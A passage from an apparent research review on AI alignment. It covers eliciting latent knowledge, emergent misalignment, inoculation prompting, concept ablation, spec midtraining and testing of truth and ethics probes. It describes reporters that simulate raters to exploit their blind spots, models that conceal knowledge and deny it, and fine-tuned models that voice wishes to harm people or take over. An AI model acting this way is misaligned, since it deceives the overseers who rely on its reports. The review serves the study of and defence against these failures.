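For a value concept, the human simulator corresponds to rater approval. A model may represent that the widower does not need the insurance. A direct translator would use that information to judge the salesman, while a human simulator would use only what a rater could notice.

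### An impossibility theorem and its conditions

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an answer as truthful if it matches the facts, and as honest if it is the most probable one under the AI's own model of the world. In one of their examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect. All the training labels are right, but the engineer would miss subtle faults in code written to deceive. Predicting whether code is correct and predicting the engineer's verdict are both optimal in training, but they give different answers on the deceptive code.

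The theorems concern "robustly capable" agents, which behave optimally by the training objective in every situation that training covers. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such agent simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, any training method that does not favor some robustly capable agents over others can still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

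Learnable mistakes push training towards the simulator but don't guarantee it, because real training may not produce an optimal agent. A commenter on *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge (Burns, Ye et al.)* similarly objected that rewards strengthen circuits in a network, so an imperfect grader won't necessarily produce a model that exploits the grader's errors. The feature-strength experiments give this objection some support, since even many conflict cases sometimes failed to move a classifier away from a salient feature. A few mistaken labels might likewise fail to move a model away from ethics, but only if ethics were the more salient concept. The low ranks of lying and harmfulness make that doubtful.

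The theorem about perfect training labels allows another solution. A training method can prefer one reporter for reasons other than its answers, such as how it computes them.

### Attempts to favour the direct translator

Christiano and colleagues tested such ideas on paper. One person proposed a training method and another looked for a possible world in which it would fail. They rejected a method if they found a single plausible failure, so a rejected method might still work in practice.

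One way to get better labels is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool an observer and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws, and the operator exploits one that the observer doesn't think of. The observer suspects nothing, but the operator's label is correct, so training on it penalizes a reporter that simulates the observer. However, a reporter that simulates a person who checks all hundred flaws would fit the operator's labels and still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody knows.

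AI assistants could extend what people know, and so what they can label. But ordinary training may give a network knowledge far more efficiently than people and their assistants can discover and understand it. Another idea was to search for the changes to the human picture of the world that most improve its predictions, then have people label scenes using the improved picture. But the best picture for prediction might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", the same problem as in Demski's depression example.

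The remaining proposals add a penalty to the training loss that is meant to be larger for the human simulator than for the direct translator.

| Penalty on | Why the human simulator might do worse | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs a full model of human reasoning, while the translator only matches concepts. | If the predictor is large enough, matching concepts is more complicated than modelling a person. |
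| Computing time | It has to infer a person's conclusion, while the translator reuses the predictor's work. | The inferences needed for the training questions may be easy. |
| Use of the predictor's final steps | It needs the finished video. | If a thief disables the camera first, the person's belief is predictable before the theft is. |
| Compatibility with many predictors | It works with any predictor that outputs a video. | It can memorise one simple predictor and answer nonsense for all others. |
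| Inconsistency across scenes | Its answers may form patterns that make no sense together. | It can learn to pass every check that people are able to apply. |

To illustrate the consistency penalty, suppose that the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a thief. A pattern of memory access gives the thief a 49% chance of corrupting the camera, but people who see the pattern think this chance is only 1%. With this pattern, the diamond appears safe about half the time. A person who sees the diamond in place considers a successful defence and a corrupted camera equally likely, and almost never suspects both. The human simulator would therefore report each event in about 25% of scenes but both in under 1%. Because the events are actually independent, those rates imply that both should occur in about 6% of scenes. The direct translator reports a corrupted camera in 49% of scenes, a successful defence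 in 1% and both in about 0.5%, which fits independence.

A dishonest reporter could search for such telltale correlations and adjust its answers to hide them. Christiano and colleagues argued that this could take little computation, but they called their argument "very far from watertight", so the penalty may still be useful.

The Alignment Research Center later ran a contest for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among explanations that fit the video.

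In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a method could work even in the worst case at about 50%. Friedl and colleagues, writing in 2026, offer no solution. If designers had to act without one, Christiano and colleagues would train many different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. They warn that this fails if training rewards the reporters for reporting tampering or for being different from one another. A designer could similarly treat a reply as suspect if any of several differently trained ethics probes flagged it.

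### How many mistakes a preference can absorb

If a penalty did favour the intended concept, training could tolerate some patterned mistakes. For the ideal learner in the previous section, each label that fits only one of two concepts multiplies the odds in favour of that concept by 9. If the intended concept starts ahead at 100:1, two patterned mistakes reduce its lead to 100:81, and a third puts it behind at 100:729. The number of mistakes training can tolerate doesn't grow with the dataset, so a larger dataset needs a lower error rate.

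Christiano and colleagues discuss error rates as low as one in a billion and suggest ways to get close to them. Training could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better, so a doubtful judgement would have no effect. An AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong, for example by telling the rater that the widower is already insured. Designers could also look for the few labels that most affect the reporter's answers on conflict cases, and recheck or discard them.

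### Modelling what the rater believed

Designers could try to correct for evaluators' mistakes instead of preventing them. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what an evaluator believed about an AI's behaviour and using this to interpret their feedback. For example, an evaluator who approves of insecure code may value security highly but have missed the flaw.

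In a simple linear example, a rater scores each program by adding one weight if she believes it works and another if she believes it has a security flaw.

| Program | Actually works, has a flaw | Rater believes | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes, no | yes, no | 5 |
| B | yes, yes | yes, no | 5 |
| C | yes, yes | yes, yes | −5 |

Suppose the designers have scores for A and B only. If they assume that the rater saw everything, they will conclude that she gives security flaws a weight of zero. If they know that she missed the flaw in B, they can infer only that her weight for "works" is 5, and her weight for flaws could be anything. Adding program C's score lets them work out the weight for a flaw, which must be −10 because 5 plus that weight equals −5. B is therefore worth −5 by the rater's own values, although she scored it 5.

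In general, let **v** be the list of weights. Let *B* be the table of what the rater believed about each program, and *F* the table of what was true. The designers observe the scores *B***v** and want the actual values *F***v**. The scores determine these values only if every change **d** to the weights that leaves all the scores the same also leaves all the actual values the same:

*B***d** = 0 implies *F***d** = 0

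With only A and B, changing the weight for flaws violates this condition, because the change affects B's actual value but neither score. Every feature that matters therefore has to influence the rater's beliefs somewhere in the data. The designers must also know what she believed in each case and how her beliefs led to her score. If they wrongly think she noticed the flaw in B, they will again give flaws a weight of zero.

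Writing down a person's beliefs about thousands of replies is impractical, so Lang and Forré suggest building the belief model from a foundation model, meaning a large pretrained network. They haven't tested this. The human simulator would then be a useful component instead of a competing concept, because it predicts what a rater would notice. But to judge a new program like B, the designers would still need to find out that it has a flaw.

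This approach corrects raters' factual mistakes but not their values. If raters know that the widower doesn't need the insurance and still admire the salesman's technique, the inferred weights will reflect that admiration. The method therefore targets what raters would approve of if they knew the facts, which is closer to ethics than plain approval is but still a different concept.

### The case for labelling only easy cases

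A simpler precaution is to label only cases that raters judge reliably and count on easy-to-hard generalization for the rest. This removes the labelling mistakes that would favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that training would then produce the direct translator, because the predictor already contains the relevant information and translating it may be the most natural way to answer.

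The precaution can't separate ethics from rater approval, because a case is easy in this sense when the raters get it right, so the two concepts agree on it. The salesman's case is easy once raters know the widower's situation, but it then helps rule out only "sounds acceptable", not "what well-informed raters would say".

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever a certain name appeared in the prompt. Linear probes could recover the right answer from the activations even when the model's output was wrong. This is encouraging for finding the direct translator, but errors trained in on purpose may be easier to separate from the truth than a rater's beliefs are.

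The same year, Joshua Clymer and colleagues built GENIES, a set of tests for how reward models generalise from situations where people can give reliable feedback to ones where they can't. The reward models favoured personas that resembled internet text instead of learning to judge whether a reply followed instructions. The labels were consistent with several standards, and the models apparently used one familiar from pretraining.

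Both studies used models that are now several generations old. In more recent tests by Canavan and colleagues, easy labels sometimes helped but did not reliably overcome a salient distractor.

Other recent work tests whether researchers can uncover knowledge that a model conceals. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a secret word without stating it, and recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), used three families of models that act on a fact but deny knowing it. One model, for example, replied as if the user were female but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective technique overall was to write the start of the model's reply and let the model continue.

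*Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to report on the model's internal states. These methods could help show that a model represents more than its answers reveal. None of them tests whether training on easy labels generalises to hard cases, and a reporting persona could learn to say what its trainers expect.

### Easy and hard cases for values

A value question can be hard because the rater lacks a fact, as with the widower's insurance, or because people disagree even when they know all the facts. Suppose a woman promised her dying father that she would never sell the family house, and selling it would now pay for her nephew's medical treatment. People who agree about the wallet, the mockery, the clerk and the salesman may disagree about whether she should sell. Someone who looks mainly at consequences may say she should, and someone who gives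 great weight to promises may say she shouldn't.

Labels on the plain cases fit both outlooks, so a probe trained on them will apply whichever outlook its training favours to the less clear cases. Designers could eventually discover that the probe was wrong about the insurance, but there may be no correct label to check it against for the house. A confident answer there may reflect only which moral concept was more salient.

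Collecting labels on disputed cases can make matters worse, because "what the raters would say" has a definite answer even where ethics may not. Suppose 60% of raters say the woman may sell. A probe that predicts the raters gives a probability of 60% and has an average loss of about 0.67 per label. An ethics probe that is 98% sure she may sell has an average loss of about 1.58, even if its answer is defensible. An ethics probe that answers 50% has a loss of 0.69, almost as low as the rater probe's. Training on disputed cases therefore penalises a confident moral answer because raters are divided. Leaving these cases out avoids the penalty, but then training doesn't constrain the probe's answers to them.

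The theory of the human simulator covers only difficulties caused by hidden facts. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to unambiguous questions about the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and set aside the complexity and incoherence of human values. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers share the same variables and that each question refers to exactly one of them, which may not be true of "Is this ethical?"

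Christiano and colleagues suggest a way to rely less on moral labels. An AI would answer plain questions about a plan's likely results, such as whether people would be alive and safe. People would then judge the plans themselves, preferring those that keep future options open. For the flawed business plan, a model could report that the plan loses money on every box and leave the user to decide whether to borrow.

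This reduces the number of moral judgements a probe has to make, but somebody still has to choose which facts to ask about. It is also weak against subtle manipulation. If well-chosen messages slowly change a person's values, that person may still be alive, safe and content, and the answers to plain factual questions may not reveal that anything is wrong. Christiano and colleagues treat such cases as outside the narrow problem they are trying to solve. They hope to handle them by comparing what the person would conclude across many possible futures that look equally good in advance, since a conclusion that appears in only one of them is suspicious.

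## Steering fine-tuning towards the intended concept

Fine-tuning a whole model on one set of examples can teach it a value, a rule or a character. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model on a thousand replies that point out flaws in users' business plans. The model could learn to protect users' interests, to mention losses whenever a question involves money, or to behave like a blunt accountant, and all three fit every example. If a user later shares a poem for a dying parent, a model that learned the value would respond with tact, while one that learned the character would criticise the rhymes. The rule wouldn't apply, because the poem doesn't involve money.

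### The persona selection model

Three researchers at Anthropic think that fine-tuning largely works by selecting a character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, start from pretraining, in which a model has to predict what many real and fictional people would write and so learns to simulate them. Later training refines one of these characters, the assistant. Marks and colleagues predict that training on a reply makes the assistant more like whoever would have given that reply. In Bayesian terms,

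*P*(character | prompt, reply) ∝ *P*(character) × *P*(reply | prompt, character)

Suppose a helpful programmer leaves an unmentioned security flaw in 2% of programs and a malicious one does so in 50%. Each flawed program in the training data multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 25. If those odds start at 1:10,000, three flawed programs raise them to about 1.6:1. The programs contain no hostile opinions, but people who plant such flaws are more likely to have hostile opinions.

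The same reasoning applies to training that looks harmless. Marks and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants a model to keep its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) confidential. The model could answer "I don't know" or "I can't say" without revealing the prompt, but "I don't know" is a lie. Training the model to give that answer should therefore make it more willing to lie elsewhere. Similarly, rewarding the courteous salesman's reply could teach the model more than a habit of recommending insurance.

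Some evidence from inside models supports this view. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature that strongly controlled misaligned behaviour after fine-tuning and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The Assistant Axis also exists in base models, which fits this view. But Marks and colleagues warn that features kept from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned later, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains.

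### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025) then produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

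In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) measured the effect in three models fine-tuned by Turner's method. They asked each model 24 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and had another model score the answers. The share of coherent but misaligned answers rose from 0% to 12.6% in Qwen2.5 14B, 10% in Qwen3 8B and 6% in Llama 3.3 70B. These rates seem low, since literal Bayesian updating on thousands of bad examples would make a malicious character almost certain. They may be low partly because a malicious character doesn't show malice in every answer.

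Sturgeon and colleagues also used truth probes, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. In the misaligned Llama model, the scores of false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28. When they instead fine-tuned Llama to play historical figures such as Darwin, the scores of false beliefs from those figures' times rose by only 0.05. The misaligned model also maintained false claims in 56% of challenges, compared with 14.2% for the role-playing models. Narrow training on harmful examples can therefore change a model more deeply than training it to play a role.

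Examples of bad medical advice fit both a narrow trait, "gives bad medical advice", and a broad one, "gives harmful advice", so it isn't obvious why a model should learn the broad one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated this in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. According to the summary in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, they found that the generally misaligned solution consistently reached a lower loss, even on the narrow dataset. One possible reason is that the broad trait only requires shifting a concept the model already has, while the narrow trait also requires a condition that limits the shift to medicine.

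Even if good traits spread as easily, training a model on a few kinds of ethical reply might not make it ethical in general. The model could instead learn to say what people approve of. That trait is as broad as doing what is right, so a preference for broad traits wouldn't favour ethics over approval.

### Doubts about the persona account

Soligo, Turner and colleagues also found that models misaligned by different datasets shared nearly the same misalignment direction, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) showed in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that this similarity depends on the datasets. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the average cosine between misalignment directions was 0.77 for bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 for bad medical advice and insecure code. When the researchers rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment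 fell by 52.5% on average.

They also predicted which prompts would draw harmful answers. For 822 user prompts, they measured each one's distance from the training examples in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers. On a less selective set of prompts, the correlation averaged −0.75 for fine-tuned models and only −0.08 for models that were just instructed to be evil.

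Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil persona. Their evidence is good, but three of their four datasets have a confounder, because the open-ended questions were closer to the training examples and also leave more room for a harmful answer. The results still allow a weaker persona account, in which training makes the assistant malicious mainly in contexts that resemble the examples. If so, a designer who trains a model on honest business advice can't assume it will also be honest about medicine or friendship.

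Superficial features of the data can also mislead researchers about how lasting such a change is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to remove misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length. When response lengths were equalised, models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment.

### Inoculation prompting

If a reply is evidence about the character who gives it, changing the prompt can change what the reply is evidence for. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, but leaves the replies unchanged. The instruction is then omitted when people use the model. Suppose both programmers would plant a flaw 95% of the time if a user asked for one. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds of the malicious programmer by 0.95/0.95 = 1, which leaves the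 odds unchanged. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which encourages acting rather than bullying.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest a mechanism in *Inoculation Prompting* that doesn't depend on characters. An instruction that already brings out the trait makes the replies less surprising to the model, so training changes the model less. If the model gives the trait a probability *p*, the loss is −ln *p*, and each example raises the trait's log-odds by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*. For a model that would answer in Spanish 1% of the time, 1 − *p* is 0.99. An instruction that raises this probability to 95% lowers 1 − *p* to 0.05, which makes the effect of each example about a twentieth as strong.

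In one test of this method, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on answers to maths questions that were always in Spanish and always in capitals. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When they included an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The data contained no conflict cases, such as English in capitals, so the instruction alone determined which trait the model expressed. But inoculating against Spanish, by training with the Spanish instruction, also weakened the learning of capitals in GPT-4.1, though not in Qwen2.5-7B. Inoculation is probably more likely to weaken the intended concept when the two concepts are as close as ethics and approval.

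The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviours. One dataset contained insecure code, another contained reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and the third contained only unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. A placebo instruction with nearly the same wording as an effective one, but no mention of faulty code, did not prevent misalignment from insecure code.

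### Inoculating against a rival concept

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently tested the technique on tasks closer to the problem of rival concepts. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews using data with the same shortcut as the earlier sentiment experiment, in which reviews that mentioned the ambiance were always favourable. At test time, they reversed the correlation. Telling the model during training to give higher scores to reviews about ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading data. Naming an irrelevant concept, such as shoe size, worked much worse.

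Wichers and colleagues also tested sycophancy. They trained Gemma 2B on maths problems in which the user always proposed a correct solution, and the model's reply praised the user, confirmed the solution and worked through the problem. Both "confirm correct solutions" and "agree with the user" therefore fitted every example. Most instructions to treat the user as correct made the model less likely to endorse wrong solutions later. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise, but mostly left agreement unchanged or increased it. Similarly, a designer who inoculates against "sounds polite" may leave "wins approval" unchanged.

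The exact wording matters too. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond". A practical way to choose an instruction is to measure how strongly it brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. In four of the five cases Wichers and colleagues examined, this measure correlated with the instruction's later success at between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth case was a base model that hadn't learned to follow instructions. No instruction brought out any reward hacking in it, so the test couldn't rank them. Models trained to be safe pose a similar difficulty. In the experiments for *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), instructions to give harmful advice often produced none, perhaps because the models refused. Asking for a "villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

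A designer could inoculate against social approval by adding "Judge this by what most people would find acceptable" to the wallet and mockery cases. Nobody seems to have tested this. The method reduces the pressure to learn approval, but a model that already judges by approval without the instruction may continue to do so.

### Traits that come back

Inoculation makes a trait rarer by default but doesn't erase it. Tan and colleagues found that the system prompt "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in models inoculated with other wording. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught a model an invented word for a setting in which bad behaviour is expected, then used the word in training prompts. The model's misalignment score was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt, but 0.51 when the prompt mentioned a quarantine, 0.43 for a simulation and 0.38 for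 a sandbox. Even a negated version of the training instruction often brought the behaviour back.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested which prompts bring back an inoculated trait in two Qwen2.5 models. Similarity between a prompt's activations and those of the training context predicted the trait's return better than similarity between the texts. This is a correlation and covers only two behaviours, but it suggests that a model inoculated against approval might return to it whenever a conversation resembles the inoculated examples, such as one about what the neighbours will think.

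*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a way to narrow the range of prompts that bring an unwanted trait back. Only examples that show the trait get the inoculation instruction. Clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements, or instructions not to show the trait. The designer must therefore know which examples are clean, and there are none when a rival concept fits every example, as in the wallet and mockery cases.

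### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, acts on the activations instead of the prompt. The designer finds a direction for the unwanted concept and removes it from the activations throughout training. If **r** is that direction, with length 1, each activation **h** becomes

**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **r**)**r**

The model then can't use whatever lies along **r** to fit the examples. After training, the designer stops removing it.

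The two-vector model from the experiments on salience shows why this could help. Acceptability has a vector **u** of length 3, ethics has a vector **v** of length 1, and the training set contains only the wallet and the mockery. Removing the direction of **u** leaves only the part of **v** at right angles to it. A probe trained by comparing averages then follows that part, and the clerk's score is

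½|**v**|²(1 − *c*²)

where *c* is the cosine between **u** and **v**. The score is positive for any cosine short of 1 or −1, so the probe judges the clerk correctly without having seen a conflict case. At *c* = 0.6 it is 0.32. At *c* = 0.95 it is only 0.05, and noise could easily swamp it.

However, the direction has to be accurate. Suppose that ethics and acceptability are at right angles, but the designer's estimate of the acceptability direction is off by 20 degrees towards some unrelated concept. Then a part of **u** with length 3 × sin 20°, or about 1.03, remains. This is slightly longer than **v**, so the probe is again wrong about the clerk. A large model may also represent acceptability in several places or recompute it in later layers.

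A test of a related method shows that the effect of blocking features depends on which concepts they relate to. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a clinical model to predict mortality and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into many separate features. Blocking features related to artefacts in the data improved the predictions, while blocking an equal number related to mortality made them worse.

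Removing the wrong direction can make a model more misaligned. Li and colleagues studied a version of Olmo that gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time because it was trained on bad medical advice. Removing the misalignment direction found in that model, after training, lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. Designers therefore can't safely assume that a direction for "approval" found with one dataset will remove approval from a model trained on another.

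### Model spec midtraining

A developer can describe the intended concept to the model before giving it any examples, instead of suppressing rival concepts. In model spec midtraining, which Chloe Li and colleagues proposed in 2026, the developer continues pretraining on documents that explain how the assistant should behave and why, then fine-tunes on examples as usual.

The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment in which two identical models were trained on the same list of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie de Meaux. The preferences fit both pro-American values and affordability. One model had first been trained on documents that explained them by pro-American values, and the other on documents that explained them by affordability. These documents determined which value each model applied beyond cheese. The first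 model later took more pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion.

This is close to what the designer of a value concept needs, but later tests suggest that the effect is fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. A dispatcher following a charter picks a qualified crew using criteria such as who has had the fewest runs this year, while one following a profit motive picks the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one of these motives. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice of crew, and tested it on cases in which they led to different choices.

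| Documents | Followed the documents' motive after agreement cases only | After replacing 2% with conflict cases that favoured the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

Two per cent of the examples is only 164, so designers with correctly labelled conflict cases may need only a few hundred to correct a model's earlier leaning. But if raters mislabel 2% of cases in a way that consistently favours approval, those labels could override what the model has learned from reading about ethics. Asking a model about its values would not reveal the change, because the 90% and 13% models discussed and endorsed the charter about equally in conversation.

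Baines and colleagues also tested whether the documents could teach rules that the fine-tuning examples never showed. Fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, reading the charter raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The improvement shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed a dispatcher applying those two clauses with documents that only described such behaviour. Much of the effect may therefore come from examples inside the documents rather than from understanding the reasons.

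The training method also matters. In Gemma 4 26B, the charter documents increased charter choices by 34% after ordinary fine-tuning on agreement cases, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning on the same kind of case without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after training for reasoning. But Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that documents about a model's constitution improved behaviour on new tasks even after reinforcement learning. The difference is hard to explain, because developers use different documents and training methods and don't always publish them. Most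 of Baines and colleagues' results come from one training run per condition in a deliberately simple world.

### Rivals that nobody has listed

Inoculation needs a description that elicits the rival, and ablation needs the rival's direction. A broad description can sometimes cover a rival that the designer hasn't identified. Tan and colleagues trained a model to misbehave whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. An instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token" largely prevented this, although it didn't name the trigger. An instruction that mentioned unusual behaviour but no trigger worked much less well. "Say whatever would please the person grading this" might cover several forms of approval-seeking but would probably miss a rival such as "follows the letter of the law".

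Ablation can remove a rival concept that nobody listed in advance if a tool such as a sparse autoencoder isolates it and a person recognises it. For example, someone might notice a feature for legal language among those that the ethics examples activate, and ablate it during training. Ablating every unfamiliar feature would be risky, since one of them might be part of the model's concept of ethics.

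Model spec midtraining is the only method of the three that doesn't require knowledge of the rival concepts, because the documents describe the intended one. A document that explains why the clerk was right to expose the fraud counts against approval, obedience and legalism, whether or not its writer had them in mind. But the model has to interpret the reasons as the writer meant them, and the results on the charter's two undemonstrated clauses show how far a model can fall short of that even when the rules are precise. "Act ethically" is much less precise, and documents that praise ethical conduct could also teach the model to talk like someone who cares about ethics.

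## Testing which concept was selected

After training a probe or a model, a designer still has to find out which concept it follows. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because most test cases are usually agreement cases. The designer can learn more by scoring the conflict cases separately, changing the conditions under which the probe reads the activations, and changing the activations themselves.

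### Separate scores for agreement and conflict cases

Suppose a designer tests an ethics probe on 1,000 cases. In 50 of them, or 5%, ethics and social acceptability give different answers. The probe gets 97% of the agreement cases right but only 12% of the conflict cases, so its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 12% ≈ 93%

The probe tracks acceptability, the rival concept, although its results look like those of a good ethics probe that makes a few mistakes. Each case has only two possible answers, so a probe that matches ethics on 12% of the conflict cases matches acceptability on the other 88%. Scored against acceptability, its overall accuracy is about 97%.

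The number of conflict cases matters as well as their share. If a probe gets six of 50 conflict cases right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on such cases is roughly 6% to 24%, clearly below the 50% expected by chance. A test set of 100 cases would include only five conflict cases, and random guessing would get at most one of them right 19% of the time.

A score near 50% on the conflict cases is harder to interpret. The probe might weigh the two concepts equally, track some third concept, or label every conflict case "no". A probe that always labels them "no" gets every case like the courteous salesman right and every case like the clerk wrong, so the designer should also score the two kinds of case separately. If the clerks get higher scores than the salesmen, the AUROC on the conflict cases is high and only the threshold needs changing. With several rivals, each one needs its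 own set of conflict cases, like the three sets that von Klinski and colleagues built for rivals of truth.

### Negated statements and the choice of layer

Even a probe that scores well on both kinds of case may depend on the wording of the test sentences. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recall their earlier work on truth probes that other researchers had trained on claims such as "Paris is the capital of France", with no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even if they gave the probes some training on other negated sentences.

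*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions this conclusion and suggests that success depends more on the language model than on the probe. The researchers trained probes on affirmative statements in models ranging from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 70B, then tested them on negated statements about the same topics. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar.

The layer also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using simple factual statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. Probes from the middle layers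 got both kinds right.

An AUROC near 0 is more informative than one near 0.5 because it means the probe consistently tracks something whose correlation with truth reverses under negation. This could be whether the city and the country belong together.

| Statement | City and country match | True |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia. | no | no |
| Paris is not in Australia. | no | yes |
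| Paris is not in France. | yes | no |

The concepts "match" and "true" agree on the affirmative statements and conflict on the negated ones. A probe that detects only the match would therefore score 1 on the affirmative statements and 0 on the negated ones.

Poulis and colleagues attribute the failure more generally to surface features of the sentence. They compared a general truth direction, which tracks truth in both affirmative and negated sentences, with a direction that reverses under negation. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and in the middle layers the general direction dominated. The model seems to first compute whether the statement would be true without the "not", then combine that with the "not" in later layers.

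A value probe could fail in the same way. "It was right to return the wallet" and "It was not right to return the wallet" describe the same pleasant act, and a probe from an early layer might respond to the act rather than to the claim about it. The negated versions are easy to write because the designer only has to reverse each label.

### Other prompts and harder questions

Poulis and colleagues also compared prompts containing only the statement with prompts that first asked "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, in some layers, the truth directions from the two versions were almost at right angles, and probes trained on the plain statements lost much of their accuracy on the question format. The instructions sometimes helped probes transfer between tasks. A probe trained on two-step sums generalised only weakly to facts about cities when the model read plain statements, but reached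 an average AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt asked for an evaluation.

A probe can also fail on harder versions of the task it was trained on. Poulis and colleagues built harder tasks from the same knowledge of cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on the two-city version had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city version, while a probe trained directly on five cities reached 0.82, so the information was present but the first probe missed it. Difficulty may not be the only cause, because longer lists also make longer sentences. The study covered only four models, each with at most about nine billion parameters.

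This is a concern for any probe meant to judge whether a reply is right "counting everyone it affects". Returning a wallet affects one person in an obvious way, but judging a factory closure may require the model to track effects on workers, customers and neighbours. That is closer to counting cities than to recalling where Paris is. No one seems to have tested moral probes on cases graded by the number of people affected.

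### When transfer across topics counts against a probe

Researchers have long disagreed about whether one truth direction works across subjects. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides are partly right, because a model contains some directions that work for almost every kind of truth, some for a few kinds and some for only one. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical statements such as "I told the jury the correct information". Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the other four.

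Generalising to unrelated subjects is a good sign in a truth probe but a warning sign in an ethics probe. If a probe trained on ethical statements also recognises that a triangle has three sides, it may be following a general concept of "correct" rather than anything specific to ethics. A designer should therefore test an ethics probe on statements unrelated to ethics, where it should perform near chance. Social approval also fits the training labels, because the ethical statements describe behaviour that people generally recognise as ethical or unethical.

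Ying and colleagues offer a way to look for directions specific to one domain. They trained a probe on all domains together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this to get several general directions. They also removed directions shared by groups of domains, then trained probes on single domains. The resulting directions were accurate in their own domain and near chance in the others. An ethics direction found this way could no longer track general correctness, but it could still track approval.

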